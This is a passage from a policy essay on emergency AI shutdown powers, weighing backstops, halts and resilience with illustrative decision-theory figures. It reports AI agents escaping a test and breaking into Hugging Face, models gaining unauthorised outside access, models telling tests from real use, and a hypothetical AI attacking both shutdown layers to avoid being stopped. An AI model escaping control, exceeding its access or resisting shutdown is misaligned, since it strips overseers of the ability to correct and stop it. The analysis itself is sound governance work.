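Whether an outcome is unacceptable depends on its scale. Human extinction and a pandemic that kills millions are plainly unacceptable. A disaster that kills fifty people is terrible, but societies knowingly live with comparable risks from aviation and chemical plants. Maximin is therefore hard to defend for the smallest events covered by the legal definitions of catastrophe.

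The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars of precaution agree on excluding far-fetched threats, but they need a way to tell which threats are realistic without relying on the probabilities they lack. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Resnik's answer is to ask whether there are scientific arguments for taking the threat seriously, such as a precedent, an analogy or a coherent explanation. Loss of control meets this standard, since agents escaped from an OpenAI test in July 2026. The incident is much weaker evidence for the threat of extinction, which would require a system that could defeat everyone trying to stop it.

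The condition about gains is the hardest to meet in the case of AI. Sunstein argues that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary benefits to wealth, health and safety, and anyone who expects those benefits will care about losing them. This counts heavily against a broad halt, which would sacrifice too much to meet the condition, even though it would come closer than a backstop to removing the worst case. A narrow backstop sacrifices little enough to meet the condition, because officials leave models alone until a trigger occurs. But Gardiner's reasoning also assumes that the cautious option guarantees a tolerable minimum, and a backstop can't guarantee one because it might fail to prevent the worst case.

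Critics of Rawls also objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin. Such a person would turn down a near-certain fortune because of a one-in-a-million chance of ruin. Sunstein replies that the example includes the probabilities that people under uncertainty do not have. His reply is weaker when the uncertainty is bounded. If a regulator knew that the chance of disaster was between 0.02% and 0.05%, strict maximin would still require the regulator to treat that chance as decisive.

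Better evidence would weaken some arguments for focusing on the worst case more than others. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes ambiguity aversion from risk avoidance. People who are averse to ambiguity decide as if the unknown probabilities were unfavourable, so they should become less cautious as research narrows the range of plausible probabilities. People who avoid risk give extra weight to bad outcomes because they are bad, and could continue to do so even once the probabilities were known.

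### Three options compared

The numbers in this table are illustrative. They compare no backstop, a narrow backstop and a complete halt to advanced AI development, both if a catastrophe is coming and if it isn't.

| Option | Cost if no catastrophe is coming | Cost if one is coming | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backstop | 0 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Narrow backstop | 1 | 500 | 400 |
| Broad halt | 40 | 100 | 40 |

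Under maximin, the halt is the better choice because its worst loss is 100, against 500 for the backstop. It is also better under minimax regret, since choosing the halt means losing 40 more than necessary if no catastrophe comes, while choosing the backstop means losing 400 more than necessary if one does. If the two futures are treated as equally likely, the halt is still better, with an expected loss of 70 against about 250. On these figures, deep uncertainty alone supports a halt rather than a narrow backstop.

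The backstop would be the better choice under both rules if a halt were expensive enough. If the halt's cost rose by the same amount in both columns, this would happen under minimax regret once the halt cost more than 220 with no catastrophe coming, and under maximin once that cost exceeded 440.

The backstop does much better once people accept even a rough probability. If *p* is the probability that a catastrophe is coming, the expected costs are:

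- No backstop: 1,000*p*
- Narrow backstop: 1 + 499*p*
- Broad halt: 40 + 60*p*

The backstop has the lowest expected cost when *p* is between about 0.2% and 8.9%. A government that was sure *p* fell in this range would not need to know whether it was 1% or 5%, because the decision would be the same. Sunstein recommends similar reasoning, which he calls breakeven analysis, whenever uncertainty is bounded. For example, if a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion, regulators can go ahead without a more precise estimate.

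The backstop also does best in a very small exercise in robust decision making. For every probability from 0.1% to 10%, its expected cost is at most about 5 higher than that of the best option. The gap reaches about 39 for the halt and 54 for having no backstop.

These results assume that the backstop would avert half the loss. If it averted only a tenth, so that a catastrophe still cost 900, it would be the best option over a narrower range of probabilities, from about 1.0% to 4.6%. At a probability of 10%, it would cost about 45 more than the halt. If it averted less than about 2% of the loss, it would not be the best option at any probability. A rough idea of the probability is therefore enough only if people also have some idea of how well a shutdown would work.

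Published estimates fall both above and below the range. At the costs in the table, someone who accepted the survey's 21.5% would choose the halt, while someone who accepted 0.01% would go without a backstop unless it cost less than a twentieth of the table's figure. Both comparisons are rough because the estimates use different definitions of catastrophe.

### Paying for the ability to stop later

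The table describes a single decision, but governments can learn and decide again. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, in the same year, explained why this can justify caution about irreversible choices.

Suppose a government is considering a dam in a wild valley. The dam brings a gain of 10 if the valley turns out to be ordinary and a loss of 8 if it turns out to be precious, and both are equally likely. The average gain is 1, so building now looks worthwhile. But suppose waiting a year would reveal which it was and reduce the gain from a dam to 9. The government would then build only if the valley was ordinary, for an average gain of 4.5. Waiting is worth 3.5 more than building at once because the government can use what it learns. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option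 value".

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, advises that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. A backstop is such an option, because the government pays to keep legal powers, trained staff and tested equipment ready, though it may never need to use them.

The value of the backstop depends on when the evidence arrives. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening, stopping AI in time would cut the loss from 1,000 to 100, and the backstop costs 1 to maintain. If the evidence always arrived early enough, the expected saving would be 9. If it arrived early enough in half of cases, the saving would be 4.5, still well above the cost. If it arrived early enough in only one case in ten, the saving would be 0.9, which is less than the cost, and the backstop would not be worth having.

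The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments: AI systems are improving rapidly, but evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society vulnerable to serious harm. Testing before release has also become less reliable because models more often distinguish a test from real use, so developers could miss a dangerous capability. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the report, which makes no policy recommendations and so does not endorse a backstop.

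In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. With a backstop, governments instead prepare early, when they know little, and restrict a model only when they know more. If a fear proves unfounded, they lose the effort of preparing but not the use of the model. This eases the dilemma, but officials will still have to decide how much evidence justifies an order, and they may have to do so within hours.

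### Precaution against precaution

Halting AI has its own worst cases. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) accepts weak forms of precaution, such as the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. He objects to stronger forms that would forbid anything that might cause serious harm, because both regulating and doing nothing might cause it. A regulator who followed such a principle consistently would have no permitted option.

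*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the ways governments could err in deciding whether to sign a proposed treaty to stop work towards superintelligence. If they refuse to sign and the treaty's supporters are right about the danger, humanity goes extinct. If they halt development unnecessarily, they give up economic, scientific, medical and military benefits, and they may fall behind countries that reject or break the treaty. A hostile government might then gain a decisive military advantage, or a pandemic might kill millions of people whom better AI could have saved.

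Supporters of a halt can reply that these outcomes are less bad than extinction. That reply is strong if the danger of extinction is credible and halting would not increase it in some other way. But it does not address Sunstein's further worry about cost. A society that spent heavily to remove every catastrophic hazard of unknown probability might have nothing left for dangers it knew to be likely.

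The objection is weaker against a narrow backstop, whose restrictions are rare and temporary, but even a short shutdown can hurt people who depend on a model. Anthropic's withdrawal in June 2026, for instance, cut off the cyber-defenders who had access to Claude Mythos 5. A mistaken order that cut off defenders during a cyberattack could do more damage than the model it was meant to stop.

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI even though nobody agrees on the probability. They base this duty on the right to life and on precaution, which they regard as a general principle of international law, though they acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. Even if they are right, the duty does not by itself determine whether a state should choose a backstop,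 a licensing system or a ban. *There is no core to precaution* denies that any single decision rule can capture what precaution is. It points instead to the varied precautionary practices people use in navigation, which cannot be ranked as weaker or stronger.

### Resilience as an alternative

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should not build policy around speculative catastrophes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they predict that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people can remain in control of it. They see no sound basis for the probabilities that experts assign to an AI catastrophe. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, they argue, drastic measures against superintelligence will make matters worse. Restricting powerful models to a few companies, for example, would concentrate power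 and create single points of failure.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to absorb unexpected harm and recover from it. Securing vulnerable software, for instance, protects people against attackers whether or not the attackers use AI, so it is worthwhile across a very wide range of probabilities. They also want governments to reduce the uncertainty by funding research on risks and monitoring how AI fails in practice.

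The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, since the company's own defenders stopped it. But it also made loss of control look less speculative than it had when they were writing. Hugging Face could recover from the attack, but resilience helps less when harm spreads faster than people can repair it, and it does not help with extinction.

Much of a narrow backstop is compatible with resilience. A tested way to shut down agents would be useful after an ordinary malfunction as well as in a catastrophe, so its value does not depend entirely on disputed probabilities. An emergency power that let one official suspend any model in the country would be harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because it could become a single point of failure.

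## Whether a backstop supports or weakens ordinary mitigation

Chemical plants avoid a single point of failure by using two separate systems to keep a process safe. An everyday control system adjusts valves and pumps to keep temperature and pressure in their normal range. An emergency system, called a safety instrumented system, shuts the process down if a reading crosses a fixed limit. It normally has its own sensors, logic unit and valves, so a fault in the everyday controls shouldn't disable it.

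Feldgoise and colleagues compare these systems to AI kill switches. In this comparison, a backstop is a second layer of protection behind ordinary mitigation. The protection it adds depends on how often it works when ordinary mitigation fails and whether people take less care because it exists.

### Reliability on demand

An emergency system is idle nearly all the time, so its faults usually stay hidden. A stuck valve, for example, causes no trouble until it has to close. Engineers therefore measure the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system will not work when a dangerous condition arises. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts emergency systems into four safety integrity levels.

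| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Share of dangerous events stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | At least 90% |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | At least 99% |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | At least 99.9% |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | At least 99.99% |

Regular testing strongly affects these figures. Suppose a valve has a 2% chance of developing a hidden fault in any year. If staff test it every year and repair any fault they find, it will be out of order about 1% of the time, compared with about 5% if they test it every five years.

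Nobody can yet assign an AI shutdown system to one of these levels with any confidence, because AI developers have nothing like the failure records that valve makers have from large numbers of identical units. Drills would help, and about 300 successes in a row would give 95% confidence that the probability of failure was below 1 in 100, but only if the drills resembled real emergencies. Developers would learn little about an AI system that resists shutdown from drills on one that accepts it.

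### When both layers fail together

Suppose ordinary mitigation misses 1 in 100 dangerous events and the backstop also fails 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both layers fail together 1 time in 10,000. But some failures may have a common cause, meaning one fault or mistake that disables both layers. If *p* is each layer's probability of failure and β is the share of failures with a common cause, then

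P(both fail) = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)<sup>2</sup>

With *p* at 1 in 100 and β at a tenth, ordinary mitigation and the backstop both fail with a probability of about 0.00108, or 1 in 925. That is about 11 times as often as if their failures were independent. A backstop that fails 1% of the time overall would then fail about 11% of the time when it is needed, after ordinary mitigation has failed.

Making the backstop itself more reliable would barely change how often both layers fail together. Even if engineers removed every failure that the backstop did not share with ordinary mitigation, the joint failure rate would still be 1 in 1,000. Halving the shared failures instead would reduce it to about 1 in 1,700.

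The explosion at the Buncefield oil depot in England in December 2005 shows how physically separate equipment can fail together. A gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a tank, so staff did not see the level rising. An independent switch should have cut off the flow, but it did not work because nobody had fitted the padlock that held its test lever in position. Poor management of maintenance had left both devices unreliable.

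Ordinary mitigation and an AI backstop could share several causes of failure:

- The same developer may run both. A company that cuts testing short to release a model sooner may also neglect its shutdown drills.
- Both may depend on the same monitoring. According to Sen. Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach by its agents in July 2026. A developer can't use its everyday controls or its emergency shutdown against an escape it has not noticed.
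- Both may rest on the same mistaken threat model. If analysts expect only biological weapons, they will design the tests and the emergency triggers around biology, and a different danger could get past both.
- Both may use the same accounts and networks. An agent that stole an administrator's password might be able to turn off a safeguard and block the shutdown command as well.

The AI system itself may be the most serious common cause. Unlike corrosion, an AI system that was trying to avoid shutdown might look for weak points and attack both layers at once. Nobody knows what share of failures would have a common cause for AI, but if it were half, the two layers would fail together about 50 times as often as independent ones.

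An independent backstop matters more than a second set of controls in the same company. Hugging Face's defenders stopped OpenAI's agents in July partly because they worked for a different organisation and watched different systems. A government order to a developer is less independent if officials learn of the danger only from that developer.

A backstop probably can't be completely separate from ordinary mitigation. A plant can install a second thermometer, but officials have no easy second way to observe what a model is doing inside a company, so they will depend on the testing, audits and incident reports that ordinary mitigation produces. A backstop is therefore likely to work worse where ordinary mitigation is weak, which is a strong reason not to treat it as a replacement.

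### Attention to present harms

A backstop might also weaken ordinary mitigation by drawing attention and money away from harms that AI already causes. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already creating risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* criticises the editorial, arguing that people can care about both kinds of risk. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also warned against letting exaggerated fears for human existence distract policymakers, though the Lords accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

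Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks distracts people from its immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. Each participant saw five headlines with short opening texts, except in the control group, which saw none. The headlines covered either existential risks, immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. For the study, ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

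Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

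| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 scale | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1–5 scale | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1–10 scale | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

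Researchers usually treat a P-value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their P-values because they tested many hypotheses, and some would have looked significant by chance. Only one of the seven results suggests distraction. It narrowly misses the 0.05 threshold and did not reappear in the larger third study. Participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

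This is good evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses. It is much weaker evidence about governments. A participant can rate both dangers highly, but a parliament has limited time and a regulator has a limited number of engineers. The experiments also tested brief exposure to headlines, whereas an agency might spend years running a backstop. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts the result for individuals but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

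Talk of catastrophe may also have less political influence than the critics fear. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, found that appeals based on existential risk had not produced lasting public mobilisation. In their tests with 1,063 people, concern rose when messages were about nearer harms such as unemployment and mental health. The study came before the escapes of summer 2026, which may have changed public opinion.

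The practical risk is that a backstop and ordinary mitigation would compete for the same specialists. If a government staffed a shutdown office by moving people out of the team that tests models, it would weaken ordinary mitigation regardless of what the public thought. A separate budget would avoid most of that problem.

### Would developers take less care?

People sometimes respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, which economists and psychologists call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that safety equipment required in American cars had not reduced total road deaths, because better-protected drivers drove less carefully and killed more pedestrians. In theory, someone who expects a smaller loss from an accident has less reason to spend time and money avoiding one.

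Later research found that the effect varied with the measure. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied American seat-belt laws and found that belts reduced deaths inside cars, with no significant evidence that drivers became more dangerous to other people. But in a Munich experiment, taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and hidden sensors recorded very hard braking more often in the taxis that had them. One plausible explanation is that anti-lock brakes, unlike seat belts, let a driver go faster and brake later.

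Banking provides evidence about how companies respond to a backstop. Deposit insurance protects savers if a bank fails, so savers have less reason to avoid risky banks, and banks can take bigger risks. Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache (2002) compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially in countries with weak institutions.

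Unlike deposit insurance, a shutdown order imposes a loss on the developer. When Anthropic withdrew its two newest models in June 2026, it lost the use of products it had spent heavily to build. A company that expects officials to suspend a dangerous model has an extra reason to make it safe. A backstop is more likely to encourage risk-taking when a company is deciding whether to release a model. Managers with doubtful test results might release it because they could withdraw it later, much as the taxi drivers relied on being able to brake later.

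Developers would have to become much more careless to cancel out the benefit of an effective backstop. If a backstop stopped 89% of the dangerous events that got past ordinary mitigation, the public would be worse off only if developers let through more than nine times as many. If it stopped half, letting through twice as many would cancel the benefit. The public is therefore most at risk of ending up worse off when people trust a backstop that rarely works.

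Regulators could limit how much a backstop weakens ordinary mitigation by not letting developers count it when they justify a release. Chemical engineers count an emergency system when they decide how much other protection a plant needs, but they can estimate how often that system will fail. Until AI developers can estimate this for a backstop, a model should have to be safe enough to release without one.

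### An excuse for having no other rules

Politicians or companies might also point to a shutdown power as proof that they had dealt with AI risk. Such assurances can require very little, as developers' promises to stop show. Sen. Sanders's office quotes Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic as saying they would stop, halt or pause development if it outpaced their ability to keep it safe. In September 2026 the office complained that none of them had taken "meaningful steps to back up these words". The complaint came from campaigners for a ban, but a promise to stop is indeed weak without a testing schedule or outside check.

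A related problem arises when a law provides emergency powers but also blocks other rules. The FRONTIER Act, which pairs routine duties with emergency orders, would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. The bar would do little harm if the federal duties were strong, but if they were weak, states could not require better everyday protection against catastrophe.

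Lawmakers have so far shown little sign of choosing shutdown powers instead of ordinary rules. California's recommendations combine a shutdown power with incident reporting and audits. Legislators could still pass the shutdown power and drop the reporting and audits, but officials would then lack the evidence they need to use the power.

### Harm without a decisive event

Even a reliable backstop needs something to act against. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive risks, in which an extremely powerful AI system causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative risks. In the second type, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

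She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. By then, AI-generated propaganda has made public debate nearly impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust, automation has eliminated almost 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and household devices have become tools for criminals. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot organise a response.

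A backstop might help at the end of this scenario by stopping the systems behind the cyberattack. But society would still be fragile, and another shock, perhaps unrelated to AI, could bring it down. Officials could not have used a narrow backstop earlier, because no single deepfake or lost job would justify an emergency order. Kasirzadeh therefore recommends both a coordinated emergency response for decisive risks and a network of bodies that would monitor particular sectors and share warnings about accumulating damage, as financial regulators do for the banking system.

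Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that might have no triggering event. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. If AI did most of the work, companies would no longer need workers, and governments would no longer depend on workers' taxes. Firms that kept people in charge would lose to faster competitors. People might still vote and even grow richer for a time, while gradually losing influence over what happened to them.

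Every AI system in this account could be doing what its owner wanted. There would be no rogue model to shut down, and each step would look like an ordinary business decision. Dependence on AI would also make a backstop harder to use. Officials can suspend a chatbot with little disruption, but they would hesitate to suspend systems that ran hospitals, tax collection and food distribution. If the drift went far enough, a government could have the legal power to stop AI but be unable to use that power without causing a disaster.

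Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much economic and political decision-making AI takes over, requiring human oversight of important decisions, and taxing AI revenue. They expect limits on AI's influence to serve "mostly as stopgaps", because countries that accept them may lose out to countries that don't. Another of their warnings also applies to emergency powers. They say that giving the state more power to correct the economy makes people more dependent on the state, just as it becomes less dependent on them.

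Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that events would unfold this way because, he argues, both scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but omit feedback that would slow or reverse the trend. People who lose jobs or influence usually organise, protest and vote for someone else, and he thinks serious social conflict could begin before the most advanced AI arrives. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and resist, but argue that companies enriched by AI would use their wealth to shape politics and public opinion.

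If Jedlička is right, people are less likely to slide into powerlessness without resisting. That would not give a backstop a larger role, because the resistance he describes would work through elections, labour disputes and legislation. Whether or not he is right, protection against gradual harm has to come from ordinary law and politics.

### One layer, a pause or ordinary law

Supporters of a layered approach accept these limits and still want a backstop. Kasirzadeh's proposal, the FRONTIER Act and California's recommendations all take this approach. The argument assumes that the layers fail independently. If they do, even a backstop that covered only sudden catastrophes and failed one time in five would stop four in five of the sudden catastrophes that every other measure had missed. The argument is weaker if both layers tend to fail for the same reasons, or if a mistaken order would do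 serious damage.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked for something broader in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter doesn't call for a pause, although people sometimes group it with demands for one. The signatories want the means to slow the whole field if that becomes necessary. Like a narrow backstop, these tools would be held in reserve, but they would affect every leading developer instead of one dangerous model.

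Others think it is a mistake to wait for a trigger. The AI Safety Newsletter reports that over 50,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute letter for a moratorium on superintelligence. The Sanders and Casar bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced models until a new federal department had staff and safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

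The strongest reason for a ban is that a shutdown may fail against the very system that makes it necessary. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who supports the bill, as saying that existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path. Anyone who agrees should prefer a halt, which was already the best choice under the illustrative costs used earlier once the probability of catastrophe exceeded about 9%. The bill's supporters do not reject emergency powers. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the new department could order dangerous systems to be taken offline or made inoperative.

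A ban has difficulties that a narrow backstop avoids. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. Regulators would have to decide when a steadily improving product had crossed that line. During the pause, developers could not modify or fine-tune covered systems, which might stop them from fixing safety flaws unless the rules made an exception. The bill would make a worldwide ban American policy, but it could not compel other countries to agree, so the United States could still fall behind its rivals.

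The bill faces long odds in a Republican Congress, according to Cappelletti, and both versions were still in committee in the autumn. Sanders plans to revive it in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. Public support for a pause is much broader than those odds suggest. Frazier cites a September poll in which half of American adults said AI development should pause.

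People who think ordinary law and mitigation are enough would reject both a ban and a new emergency power. Some, like Narayanan and Kapoor, put resilience first. Others worry more about competition, as the Trump administration did when it ruled out mandatory licensing. Both groups can point out that existing law already provides some emergency measures. Judges can issue injunctions before harm occurs, criminal law covers hacking and weapons, and companies that injure people may have to pay damages. Whatever protection a new power offered, it would also bring the risk of political abuse and mistaken shutdowns.

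This position is strongest for harms that society can repair. Damages deter a company only up to the company's value, so a firm worth $100 billion has no more financial reason to prevent a $10 trillion loss than a $100 billion one. An injunction works only if someone outside the company has evidence and brings a case in time. Governments can also act in an emergency without a dedicated power. Fortune reports that after the export controls on Anthropic's models, OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide access into restricted tiers because officials found that it had similar capabilities. A narrow law could at least set the conditions for such interventions in advance.

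## What should trigger an emergency measure

Lawmakers have to decide in advance what will trigger an emergency measure. They can let officials act once an AI system has done harm, once tests show that it has a dangerous capability, or once evidence suggests that it is about to do harm. In October 2026 Frazier still considered it "dangerously unclear" when a shutdown would be justified.

### Harm, capability or forecast

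Harm that has already happened is the easiest trigger to verify because officials can count deaths and losses, although it may take them longer to show that an AI system was responsible. But waiting for harm can mean acting too late. If a model has helped someone release a pathogen, switching off the model will not stop the pathogen from spreading. A harm trigger works best when harm builds up over hours or days, as in a spreading cyberattack, so that stopping the system still prevents most of it.

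Small harms can also be early signs of larger ones. The office of Rep. Ted Lieu, who sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, describes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face as a "warning shot", along with three incidents in which Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside companies during tests. A rule that required a very large loss would not allow emergency measures after incidents like these.

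A test for dangerous capabilities can give a result before any harm occurs, and a regulator can decide in advance which results would trigger an emergency measure. But a test may miss a capability, and finding one does not mean that harm is close. A model that can write destructive computer viruses today will still be able to write them next month, so an emergency halt based on capability alone would have no natural end. Test results are a better basis for lasting safeguards than for emergency measures. They justify an emergency measure mainly when a safeguard has just failed, for instance because someone has stolen the model's weights or found a way around its filters.

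A forecast of imminent harm might rest on an alert that an agent is copying its own weights, or on intelligence that a group is using a model to plan an attack. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such powers, describes a hypothetical regulator who receives evidence of an emergency and has to stop several companies' systems at once. It also says that a developer who noticed a serious problem in a competitor's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act. Forecasts give the most useful warning, but they are often wrong. They are also the easiest trigger to abuse, because an official who wanted to punish a company could more easily exaggerate a threat than invent fifty deaths.

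### When is a halt worth its cost?

The choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting for better evidence depends on four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the emergency is real.
- *L* is the loss still to come if it is real and nobody halts the system.
- *e* is the share of that loss that a halt would avert.
- *C* is the cost of the halt, which society pays whether or not the emergency is real.

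Without a halt, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, society pays *C* and still suffers the part of the loss that the halt does not avert, so the expected total is *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Halting is better when this total is smaller than *pL*, which simplifies to

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *eL* gives the lowest probability that justifies a halt, *C*/(*eL*). This threshold falls as the potential loss grows, so officials should act on weaker evidence when the possible disaster is larger. It rises if the halt is expensive or unlikely to work.

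The three kinds of trigger do well on different parts of this formula. After visible harm, *p* is close to 1, but *e* may be small because much of the damage can no longer be prevented. With a forecast, *e* may be large and *p* small. A capability test shows what a model could help someone do, so it gives better evidence about *L* than about whether anyone is about to do it.

Officials could easily overestimate *e*. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) found in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that American authorities could not lawfully cut a data centre's electricity fast enough to stop an AI system that had escaped control. In two recent events, data centres kept running on backup power after losing their grid connection. A halt that depended on cutting the power might therefore have an *e* close to zero, in which case no probability of disaster would justify its cost.

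The same problem appears in Charles Jones's simulations of spending to reduce existential risk. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that he ran 10 million of them with different assumptions. The best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of output, but in about a third of cases it was zero, because the risk was negligible or spending would not have reduced it.

### Why most alarms would be false

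Suppose an emergency occurs in 0.1% of weeks, and an alarm catches 90% of emergencies but also sounds in 1% of weeks without one. Over 10,000 weeks there would be 10 emergencies, and the alarm would catch 9 of them. It would also sound falsely about 100 times, so only 9 of about 109 alarms, or roughly 8%, would be real.

Suppose a real emergency would cost $1 trillion, and a full halt would avert half of that loss and cost $14 billion. The halt is worth its cost if the chance of a real emergency is above 2.8%, which is $14 billion divided by $500 billion. Halting on an 8% chance is therefore right, even though about 11 out of 12 such halts would be unnecessary.

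If the loss were $100 billion, the threshold would be 28%, and a full halt would be wrong. But a partial measure, such as blocking one capability or one group of users, might avert a quarter of the loss for $1 billion. Its threshold would be 4%, so officials should take it in response to the same alarm.

| Loss at stake | Measure | Cost | Lowest *p* that justifies it | Expected saving when *p* is 8.3% |
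|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Full halt | $14 billion | 2.8% | $41 billion |
| $1 trillion | Partial measure | $1 billion | 0.4% | $21 billion |
| $100 billion | Full halt | $14 billion | 28% | $4.1 billion |
| $100 billion | Partial measure | $1 billion | 4% | $2.1 billion |

The main case for graduated steps is that officials who could only choose between a full halt and nothing would have to ignore most alarms about medium-sized disasters. A partial measure also makes a full halt harder to justify, because the extra protection must be worth the extra cost. Moving from the partial measure to the full halt costs another $13 billion and averts another quarter of the loss. With $1 trillion at stake, that is worthwhile if *p* is above 5.2%, and with $100 billion at stake, only if *p* is above 52%.

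Reducing false alarms improves the system much more than catching the last few emergencies. If the alarm caught 99% of emergencies instead of 90%, 9% of its alarms would be real instead of 8%. If it still caught 90% but sounded in only 0.1% of quiet weeks, 47% of its alarms would be real.

A quick check can help in the same way. Suppose engineers check each alarm, confirming 90% of real emergencies and wrongly confirming 10% of false alarms. A confirmed alarm would then be right about 45% of the time, assuming the engineers don't make the same mistakes as the alarm. With $100 billion at stake, that would justify a full halt if the only alternative were to do nothing, but the alarm would have to be right 52% of the time if the partial measure were also available. But the damage may spread during the check. With $1 trillion at stake, waiting for even a perfect check would be worthwhile only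 if a halt afterwards could still avert at least about 34% of the loss, compared with 50% at the start. Officials could limit the damage in the meantime by imposing the partial measure at once.

OpenAI has adopted a version of this approach. According to Goryachev (2026), in September the company described a system that sends automated alerts to researchers and security engineers, who have 30 minutes to verify them. OpenAI's stated goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. That would eliminate the 30-minute wait but also the human check, so the system would need a much lower rate of false alarms.

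All the figures in this example are invented, and nobody knows how often a real AI alarm would be wrong. If emergencies occurred in 0.01% of weeks instead of 0.1%, an alarm would be right less than 1% of the time. A full halt would then not be justified even with $1 trillion at stake, but a partial measure still would be.

False alarms can also erode trust, which the example leaves out. At the original rates, an alarm would sound about every 21 months, and officials would catch a real emergency about once every 21 years, probably after ordering around eleven needless halts. By then, people judging the system on its record might have abolished it, and companies might have stopped taking it seriously. Less disruptive partial measures are easier to keep using after a run of false alarms.

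### What would stopping a major model cost?

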